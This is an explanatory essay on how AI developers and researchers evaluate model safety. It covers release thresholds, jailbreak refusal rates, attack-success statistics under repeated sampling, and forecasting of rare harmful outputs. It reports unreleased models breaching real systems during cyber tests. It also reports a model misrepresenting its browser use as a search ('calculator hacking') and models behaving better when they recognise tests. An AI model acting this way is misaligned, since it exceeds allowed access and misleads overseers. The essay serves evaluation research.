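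Testers therefore need a safety margin. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic required a sixfold buffer in scale between the model it was testing and the threshold, and set aside 1% of computing for elicitation. An engineer can work out the safety factor a beam needs by breaking a few beams, but Anthropic had no equivalent way to derive its figures. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low. It replaced both figures with a general requirement to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how much further progress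 would add.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders accept or reject it. The case for caution is that wrongly releasing a model could do far more harm than wrongly delaying it. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $1 billion, and the disaster it would prevent would cost $500 billion. Counting money alone, the delay is worth it if release would add more than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of that disaster, so a developer that requires proof of danger before delaying would release some models it should have held back.

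### Why ordinary use is a poor guide

A sample of ordinary use misses the rare people who matter, and it has less obvious defects as evidence about catastrophic misuse. Attackers search for the conditions in which a model fails, so their conversations are not a random sample of any population. The methods they will use next year may also not exist yet. Shevlane and colleagues note that a model could gain abilities by using later models as tools.

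Some models have caused harm before they had any customers, when there was no ordinary use to sample. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

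These incidents also show that testing itself carries risk. Shevlane and colleagues had written in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread could let it spread. As evaluators get better at eliciting a model's capabilities, they have to contain the model more carefully. Their test questions and techniques can also help attackers, which is one reason developers publish less about these tests than critics would like.

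Real use is still informative for frontier-risk evaluators. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to monitor it and design new tests around what they find, because users discover applications and prompting tricks that nobody in the laboratory thought of. On this view, evaluators can use records of use to form hypotheses about danger, but they can't treat a month without incidents as evidence of safety.

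### A model above the threshold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the steps work when the answer is yes. OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" capability could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

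On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence at that stage as preliminary, but the company immediately tightened its monitoring of Astra. After both this finding and the Hugging Face breach, it reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold.

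OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the deciding evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much further an ability extends, and OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

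A working attack is better evidence than any benchmark score because it proves that the model can produce such an attack. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to many critical systems and the company's published examples mostly concern browsers and one operating system. It erred on the side of caution when generalising from them.

Two days after announcing this result, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections, including stricter refusals, automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and tests for misalignment before internal use. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In its tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Under the frontier-risk standard,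 the other 8.5% matter most. An attacker can try again, so the case for release depends on the other layers of protection stopping the attacks that Astra does not refuse.

The episode also tested OpenAI's framework. In 2025 the company had promised to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still planning the update when Astra did. OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether those requirements met the Critical standard, because the framework had never defined one.

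### Anthropic's move from preset levels to arguments

Anthropic's first policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls, and specified in advance the tests that would show when a model needed the next level. Specifying the tests in advance is attractive because it is hard for a company to dismiss the result of a test it has already agreed to.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and a fixed test could miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. One of the original thresholds had been too low. Anthropic had planned to strengthen its safeguards for any model that could replicate and survive on its own, but later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did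 not require stronger safeguards.

A complete rewrite in February 2026 did the same for safeguards, dropping the preset lists of controls for future models. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. In it, Anthropic says AI is developing too fast to specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. For the threshold about students and known weapons, the developer should argue that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

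The threshold for automated research shows why a fixed test is hard to write. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Testing a single model cannot settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the definition depends partly on the pace of progress across the whole field. Even under an earlier definition, Anthropic said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, and that doing so took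 more subjective judgement than it would like.

The new approach is an improvement by the standards of validity theory, because Anthropic must now write down the argument connecting its test results to the claim that a model is safe. Under the old approach, it could pass its own test without examining that connection.

The drawback is that a developer can slant an argument more easily than a pass mark. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has cut information from the public report that a reader would need to judge it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment,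 and says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic also recommends the strong argument as a standard for the whole industry, but it does not promise to meet that standard if its rivals do not. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may be true, but without such a promise, a developer could fail the standard it recommends and go ahead without breaking its own policy.

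Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, starts from Critical Capability Levels, which serve the same purpose as the other two companies' thresholds. It too now relies on more than test scores. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning" evaluations followed by a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but criticises the framework for still depending on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on internal judgement, with similarly little outside accountability.

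### Capability is not risk

An obvious objection is that a model's ability to help with a weapon does not by itself hurt anyone. Somebody must also want to use that ability, get past the safeguards, obtain materials, do the work and escape detection. Shevlane and colleagues themselves observe that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five groups a year try to make a weapon with a model's help. One in ten gets past the safeguards, one in ten of those finishes the weapon, and one in five of those escapes detection. That makes an average of 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If the safeguards did nothing, there would be one a decade, even though the model's abilities would be the same. A capability test mainly helps estimate the proportion of groups that finish the weapon, so its score does not give the chance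 of a disaster, which is needed to apply the 0.2-point rule for delaying a release.

The objection also matters in practice because overestimating risk harms people such as network defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and to cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately intends.

Shevlane and colleagues could reply that they use capability to decide which models need the strictest treatment, not to measure risk. They also list factors beyond the AI system among the limits of evaluation. Capability is a sensible place to start because a developer can examine it before release. The number of people who will try to misuse a model is largely unknown and can change quickly, and retraining can remove the safeguards on a model with published weights.

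If a model adds nothing to what an attacker could already do, it adds no risk by that route, however many attackers there are and however poor the defences. Convincing evidence that a model lacks this ability is therefore enough to rule out the risk without estimating the other factors. Developers could rely on this for years. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its confidence in releasing models had so far come from the models' own limitations, and that it would soon have to depend on safeguards instead.

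Once a model has the ability, the reply no longer works, and evaluators must measure the factors the objection raises. The companies have largely accepted this. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, the report must describe the evidence about what Anthropic's models can do and tend to do, the protections in place and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI's equivalent is a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with the protections against it and estimates the remaining risk.

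These reports answer the objection in form, but some of the quantities they need are very hard to obtain. Evaluators can attack their own safeguards and count the failures, but they have no similar way to count the people who will try to make a weapon next year, or to find out in advance how well the police and public-health services will respond. An estimate of remaining risk therefore combines measurements with guesses, and it can look more precise than the weakest guess allows.

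They also depend on the original choice of threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* examined earlier versions of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies and judged them worth having, but too vague, not cautious enough and poor on structural risks. In 2025 OpenAI narrowed its framework by removing persuasion, which Shevlane and colleagues had counted as a dangerous capability. They had also counted a serious decline in public debate as a possible extreme harm. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lie with society, and said it would deal with persuasion through its other policies and research. This is coherent for a framework about sudden disasters, but it leaves the harms that depend most on people and setting to the evaluators of social harms.

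The decision to release a model can also depend on what competitors do, so a model that was too dangerous to release in March could be acceptable in June with the same test results. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, keeps them stronger than the rival's and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic may cite the risk already coming from other developers to justify going ahead, but it must then analyse its competitors and get the approval of its board and its oversight trust.

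## Averages, gaps between groups and worst cases

Two teams can run the same model on the same prompts and publish very different numbers because they summarize the results differently. Fairness and safety researchers both use averages and worst cases. One fairness measure is the error rate of the worst-off group. Frontier-risk tests often report an average, such as the 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that GPT-6 Astra refused. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, observes that almost every benchmark of language-model safety or quality reports a mean.

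Fairness and frontier-risk researchers both have reason to distrust a mean, because it hides the variation they worry about. In fairness research this is variation between people, and in frontier-risk research it is variation between prompts and between repeated attempts.

### Six summary figures

Suppose an evaluator knows the chance *p* that the model fails on a single try of a given prompt. For each group of users, the evaluator also knows the error rate *e*, the rate of good outcomes *s*, and the group's share of all use, *w*.

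| Figure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of p over all prompts; for groups, w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … | The overall rate of failure |
| Group gap | Highest e − lowest e | The difference between the worst-off and best-off groups |
| Impact ratio | Lowest s ÷ highest s | The same comparison as a proportion |
| Worst-group error | Highest e | The rate of failure in the worst-off group |
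| At least one success in K tries | Average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ over all prompts | The share of prompts that work for an attacker who can try each one K times |
| Tail probability | Share of prompts with p > t | How common it is for a prompt's risk to exceed a chosen level t |

People who study attacks count a model's failures as "successes" because they are successes for the attacker. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. This assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays the same.

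### When an average hides a group

Suppose our imaginary chatbot answers 2% of questions incorrectly for 90% of its users and 12% incorrectly for the other 10%. If every user asks the same number of questions, the mean error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. The gap between the groups is ten percentage points, and the worst-group error is 12%.

Now suppose the developer can either halve the majority's error rate to 1% or cut the minority's from 12% to 3%, but not both. Either choice brings the mean down to 2.1%, so the mean gives no reason to prefer either. But the first option would leave the worst-group error at 12% and widen the gap to 11 points.

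The gap between groups is also a flawed measure, because a developer can close it by making the service worse for the better-served groups. If every group gets wrong answers 12% of the time, the gap is zero. Making the service worse in this way doesn't reduce worst-group error, but neither does helping anyone outside the worst-off group.

The impact ratio comes from employment law. Guidelines that American agencies adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence that a hiring test disadvantaged some group. The ratio suits hiring, where good outcomes are scarce, but it is a poor guide to rare harms. In the chatbot example, 98% of the majority's answers are right and 88% of the minority's, so the ratio is 0.90 and the chatbot passes, even though the minority gets wrong answers six times as often. If a system insulted 0.1% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio would be 0.99,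 even though the second group was insulted at ten times the rate.

Worst-group error is also hard to estimate, because small groups give noisy results and the evaluator picks out the highest. If 20 groups each have a true error rate of 3% and a test asks the chatbot 50 questions from each group, the probability is about 73% that at least one group will show an error rate of 8% or more by chance. An evaluator who reports discrimination against that group will usually be wrong. Adding more groups makes such false alarms more likely unless the test also includes more questions per group.

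Tail value-at-risk, also called conditional value-at-risk, is a measure from finance that comes close to combining the two communities' worst cases. Zhou describes it as how bad things get on average in the worst tenth. Like worst-group error, this tail average covers only some of the people, but the evaluator selects them by how badly they fare rather than by who they are. No group that makes up a tenth or more of the users can have a higher error rate than the worst-off tenth, so a low tail average protects groups of that size even if nobody thought to define them.

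However, the evaluator needs to know each user's risk, which takes many questions per user. With only one question per user, the 3% of users who happened to get a wrong answer would all fall in the worst tenth, and the tail average would be 30% no matter how fair the chatbot was. Machine-learning researchers have used the similarity between the two measures in training. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, group together methods that minimise the worst-off group's loss and methods that minimise a tail average.

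### When failures cluster on a few prompts

Two hypothetical models each fail on 0.1% of tries. One has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given prompt, while the other always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. If evaluators try each prompt once, they should expect the same score for both.

Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of attempts on average. The first has a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt, while the second always fails on 0.1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. If testers try each prompt 1,000 times, the first model fails at least once on about 63% of prompts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the second still fails on only 0.1%.

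Which model is more dangerous depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs the answer to one particular question and can ask it 1,000 times will probably get it from the even model and almost certainly not from the patchy one. But someone who would accept an answer to any of 1,000 questions and asks each once has a 63% chance with either model, provided the questions are a random sample. A prompt that works once on the patchy model will also work for everyone, so people can share it, and no formula in the table captures this weakness.

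Clustering also affects how evaluators should divide their tries between new prompts and repeats. With 5,000 tries, they would have a 61% chance of missing the patchy model's failures altogether if they sent 500 prompts ten times each, but a chance of under 1% if they sent 5,000 prompts once each. For the even model, the chance of seeing a failure is the same either way.

If the patchy model's bad prompts all come from speakers of one dialect, a fairness researcher would describe the clustering as discrimination. The variation between prompts is then also a gap between groups, which a mean of 0.1% doesn't show.

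With two tries, the chance of at least one success is 2m − m² − v, where m is the mean success rate and v is the variance in success rate between tasks. For the same mean, a second try adds less the more the tasks differ. *The Retry Tax* (2026) gives an example from ordinary work, where success is welcome. If every task has a 50% chance of success, two attempts complete 75% of the tasks. If half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but two attempts complete only 59%.

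Real models fall somewhere between spreading failures evenly across prompts and concentrating them in a few. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two small open models. For Google's Gemma 3n, 0.63% of responses were unsafe at both five and 150 samples per prompt, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 84 to 290. That 290 is closer to the total of about 36 expected if failures came only from prompts that always fail than to the nearly 3,500 expected after 150 samples if every prompt carried the same 0.63% risk.

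The failures were also partly predictable. A program that used only the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five tries could pick out a tenth of the apparently safe prompts, and this tenth contained about 19% of Gemma's later failures. For the other model, Qwen 2.5, the figure was about 25%. This helps an evaluator who cannot run every prompt 150 times, although most of the hidden failures were among the remaining prompts.

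The attacker's measure is unsuitable for many purposes. A bank's customers, for example, need an AI agent that gets the job right every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, therefore distinguishes between succeeding at least once in k attempts and succeeding every time. In one setting, the most consistent model completed 20 of 25 tasks (80%) at least once in eight attempts, but only eight tasks (32%) on every attempt. Both figures are correct. The higher one matters for judging what the model can do at its best, which is usually the concern in a test of dangerous capability, and the lower one for judging whether anyone should rely on it.

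### Comparing attack success rates

The most common metric in red-teaming is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Developers use it to claim that one system is safer than another, and researchers use it to claim that one attack is stronger than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often does not support such claims. In their view, a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and are valid measurements of those quantities.

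Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each request and was credited with a success if the best one succeeded. The other got one response per request. If each try has only a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two rates estimated different things, so nobody could tell from them which method was better. They compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on an old one.

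They then ran experiments on the models from that comparison. In most of the settings they tried, the average success rate per try stayed at around 20%, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries varied a great deal. In some settings more of the requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and repeated tries magnified the difference. In another experiment, 83% of the harmful requests in an existing benchmark succeeded at least once in 50 tries with no attack added. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had scored 88%. Different judges scored the two results, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from trying many times.

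Rankings of attacks and models can even reverse as the number of tries grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that an attack with a lower success rate on the first try overtook its rival by the fifteenth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse them. A version of Meta's Llama answered fewer of the questions harmfully than a version of Alibaba's Qwen at first, but more once the number of samples per question passed about 1,000. A buyer comparing the safety of the two models therefore has to specify how many times an attacker will be able to ask.

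The second condition, valid measurement, can fail because of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the 160-prompt benchmark used in their experiment. By their reading of OpenAI's policy, a helpful reply would clearly break the rules for one prompt, clearly comply for two, and be borderline for the other seven. A high success rate on such prompts is little evidence of danger.

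It can also fail because of the judge, usually another AI model, that decides whether each attack succeeded. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that evaluators should expect to measure is

h × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge detects 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, so the measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. On the second, it detects 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks much safer even though the two are equally safe, and the judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers have seen this in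 practice, with judges often mistaking one of the safe behaviours of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely making that mistake with other models.

An evaluator who knows h and f for each system can correct the measured rates with a = (measured rate − f) ÷ (h − f), which gives 50% for both systems. But to find h and f, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions on each system separately, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that studies rarely do this. The same arithmetic applies to tests for discrimination. If a judge raises more false alarms on replies to one group than on replies to another, it can report a gap when the system treats both groups the same, or hide a real one.

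False alarms matter even more when the harm is rare. If a model really fails on 0.1% of tries and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than nine in ten of the reported failures will be mistakes. The problem gets much worse when a single reported failure in many tries is enough to count a prompt as failed. With 392 tries per prompt and a 1% false-alarm rate, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 98% of prompts, if the false alarms occurred independently. Broadwater and Broadwater's judge agreed with a human reader on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses, so Gemma's responses to some of the 290 prompts on which it seemed to fail may have been harmless.

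Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red-teaming that makes no claim about rates. One confirmed example is enough to show that a failure is possible. But evaluators who want rates should keep the result of every try on every prompt, because a bad comparison often can't be repaired afterwards without those results. With them and a record of which group each prompt came from, anyone could calculate most of the figures in the table instead of relying on the one the developer chose to publish.

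### From a small test to a large deployment

Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. Evaluators who tried a million prompts would most likely miss the problem, but if users sent ten billion, about 100 would trigger it. Evaluators cannot count such failures in advance, so they have to infer how common they are from near-failures.

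In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating the probability that each prompt in a test draws a harmful response, then looking at how the highest probabilities grow as the test gets larger. Estimating probabilities captures differences that are missed by only recording whether each response was harmful. A prompt that has never drawn a harmful response may still have a probability of one in a million or one in 100.

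The quantity they forecast is Q(n), the level of risk that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. A tail probability starts from a level of risk and gives the share of prompts above it, and Q(n) starts from the share and gives the level. From Q(n) they can estimate three things about a deployment of n prompts:

- the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest value of p among the n prompts;
- the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of prompts with p above a threshold, and so a tail probability;
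- the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one harmful response if the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful response, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

The forecast depends on a pattern that Jones and colleagues found in the highest risks. When each risk is written as a power of ten, so that one in a million is 10⁻⁶, the exponent of the highest risk tends to shrink in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a risk of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a risk of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern holds, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have an exponent of about −2.7, or a risk of about one in 460,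 and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a risk of about one in 60. In practice, they put the risks on a scale where the pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values in the test, and extend it. Extreme value theory, which explains why the extremes of many different distributions behave alike, gives some reason to expect such a line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation. When they used 900 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is good for a quantity that varies over many orders of magnitude, but some of the misses were large. Over all their tests of worst-query risk for misuse, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts were too low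 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole responses, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's risk would exceed 50% in three out of four cases.

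Later work has improved the inputs. Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities with importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the alteration. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely in the copy as in the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a response. This method needed between a twentieth and a tenth as many samples as ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate a risk of around one in 10,000, which ordinary sampling would usually miss.

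In the same study, rewording a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One model had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A question about belittling someone because of their gender showed a similar pattern. This matters for fairness as well as security, because people from different backgrounds phrase the same question differently. An evaluator who tests only one wording may learn very little about the answers other people will get.

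Feng and colleagues instead forecast the share of prompts that will succeed at least once when the same prompts are tried more times. The obvious method is to try each prompt 100 times and use its success rate to calculate its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. This gives too low a forecast, because any prompt with no successes in 100 tries gets a rate of zero and is predicted never to succeed. Feng and colleagues assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve that allows for small but nonzero chances of success. If A is the share of prompts that succeed at least once in n tries, the forecast for N tries is 1 − (1 − A)(n ÷ N)ᵃ, where the exponent a comes from the fitted curve and is small when many prompts have success rates just above zero. With A at 50% after 100 tries and a at 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80%. On 159 harmful requests, the average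 error in forecasting 1,000 tries from 100 was 1.7 percentage points, against 12 for the obvious method.

A third approach breaks a rare event into steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces 20,000 or more tokens (fragments of words). For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, about a tenth of the prompts produced at least 878 tokens, a tenth of those produced at least 1,719, a tenth of those at least 8,118, and about a third of those reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives a probability of about 0.03%. The estimate required 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with the same number would have found about one case.

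The prompts were artificial, and changing the program that generated them moved the estimate for the same model by up to a factor of 100. The paper therefore presents its figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Every tail probability depends on the population of prompts as well as the model, so anyone who quotes one has to say which population they mean.

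### How far to trust a forecast of extremes

Extreme cases are rare, so estimates of them are easily wrong. Zhou tested whether the shape of the tail (how quickly outcomes become rarer as they get worse) provided information about toxic text that the mean and the tail average did not. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, a small disturbance to a model seemed to change the shape by 0.28 on the standard scale, nearly three times the smallest effect Zhou had decided in advance to take seriously. A common statistical check revealed no problem. With 30,000 prompts the difference was only 0.009, so a team that stopped at the pilot could have published a false effect.

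According to Schwarzer and Niekum, Jones and colleagues' forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the range of the test and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will be riskiest in deployment. If one dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the test but does appear in deployment, the line describes only the other prompts and the forecast will be too low.

They checked the forecast on real user prompts to chatbots that the dataset's makers had marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This measure is narrow, and the models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. But the consistent underestimates are worrying, because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

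They propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They trained small models so that the worst responses fell closer to the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. The worst-case risk also fell. They acknowledge that a model trained against a measure of risk might improve its score without becoming safer, for example by giving away the password later in its reply, so they recommend checking with measures not used in training. When they did this in a harder version of the game, they found no such leaks.

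### Rehearsing a release

A developer interested in typical use can take a more direct approach. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes information that identifies the users, and cuts each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated judge counts the bad replies, which gives a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

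Because only one reply is new, Williams and colleagues do not have to simulate how users would respond to it. They also measured how much the old conversations distorted the result. For GPT-5.4, using conversations from GPT-5.2 instead of its own distorted each forecast by at most a factor of about 2.5.

They tried the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests cover only some of the 20 kinds and use prompts that it chose because they had caused trouble before. For the kinds those tests cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, little better than chance.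 A collection of hard cases is good for finding failures but a poor guide to whether they are becoming more common.

The method did less well against a much simpler baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was no lower. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, the simulation was more accurate on eight.

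Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's term for when the model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how the tools behaved, and have since fixed one of the main suspected causes. Such errors will be harder to avoid with agents, which may make hundreds of changes to files and other systems during a task.

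Simulated conversations also look real. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the material from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The share for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to do so in a simulated conversation.

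The main limitation for frontier-risk evaluators is scale. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for that afterwards, as in importance sampling. This would not help with dangers from a new ability that nothing in the old conversations calls for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming, which the company still uses.

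### What a determined adversary changes

Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers can both use tail methods, because the same set of per-prompt risks can yield a prevalence, a gap between groups and a forecast of the worst case. But all of these calculations assume that prompts arrive at random, whereas a determined adversary chooses them.

Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in deployment come from the same population as the prompts in the test. They acknowledge that they did not study shifts between the two, and that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of prompts can be arbitrarily similar by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. For example, one person with a new idea barely changes the overall traffic but may supply all of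 its worst cases. An evaluator therefore can't justify the forecast by showing that the test prompts closely resemble last month's traffic.

The formula for K tries assumes that the chance of success is the same on every try. At 0.1% per try, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 tries. If the attacker learns something in the first ten tries that raises the chance to 5% on each of the other 90, the overall chance rises to 99%. If the developer instead closes the account after ten suspicious requests, the overall chance falls to 1%, unless the attacker can open more accounts. K therefore depends on the defences around the model and on the attacker's patience, so testing the model alone cannot establish it.

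These methods also mostly score each reply as a separate try, whereas the frontier-risk question concerns whole projects. Someone who wants help with a weapon may be able to piece that help together from 50 replies, each of which a judge would pass on its own. Every p, and every figure calculated from them, could then be zero even though the danger was real.

Developers can look for such cases by having skilled people or programs search for the worst prompt they can find. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may turn up failures so rare that nobody would meet them, and may miss others because the searchers looked in the wrong place or were less inventive than an attacker. Forecasts instead go wrong when the future doesn't resemble the sample. Because the two methods go wrong in different ways, Jones and colleagues expect developers to make better decisions about release if they weigh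 one against the other.

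## Whose use and which setting a test must represent

Every safety test score describes some set of people, requests and settings, and the two communities disagree about which set matters. Researchers of social harms want a test to represent the people a product affects and the ordinary ways they use it. Frontier-risk researchers want it to represent attackers or dangerous scenarios. These may be few, and nobody may have seen them yet.

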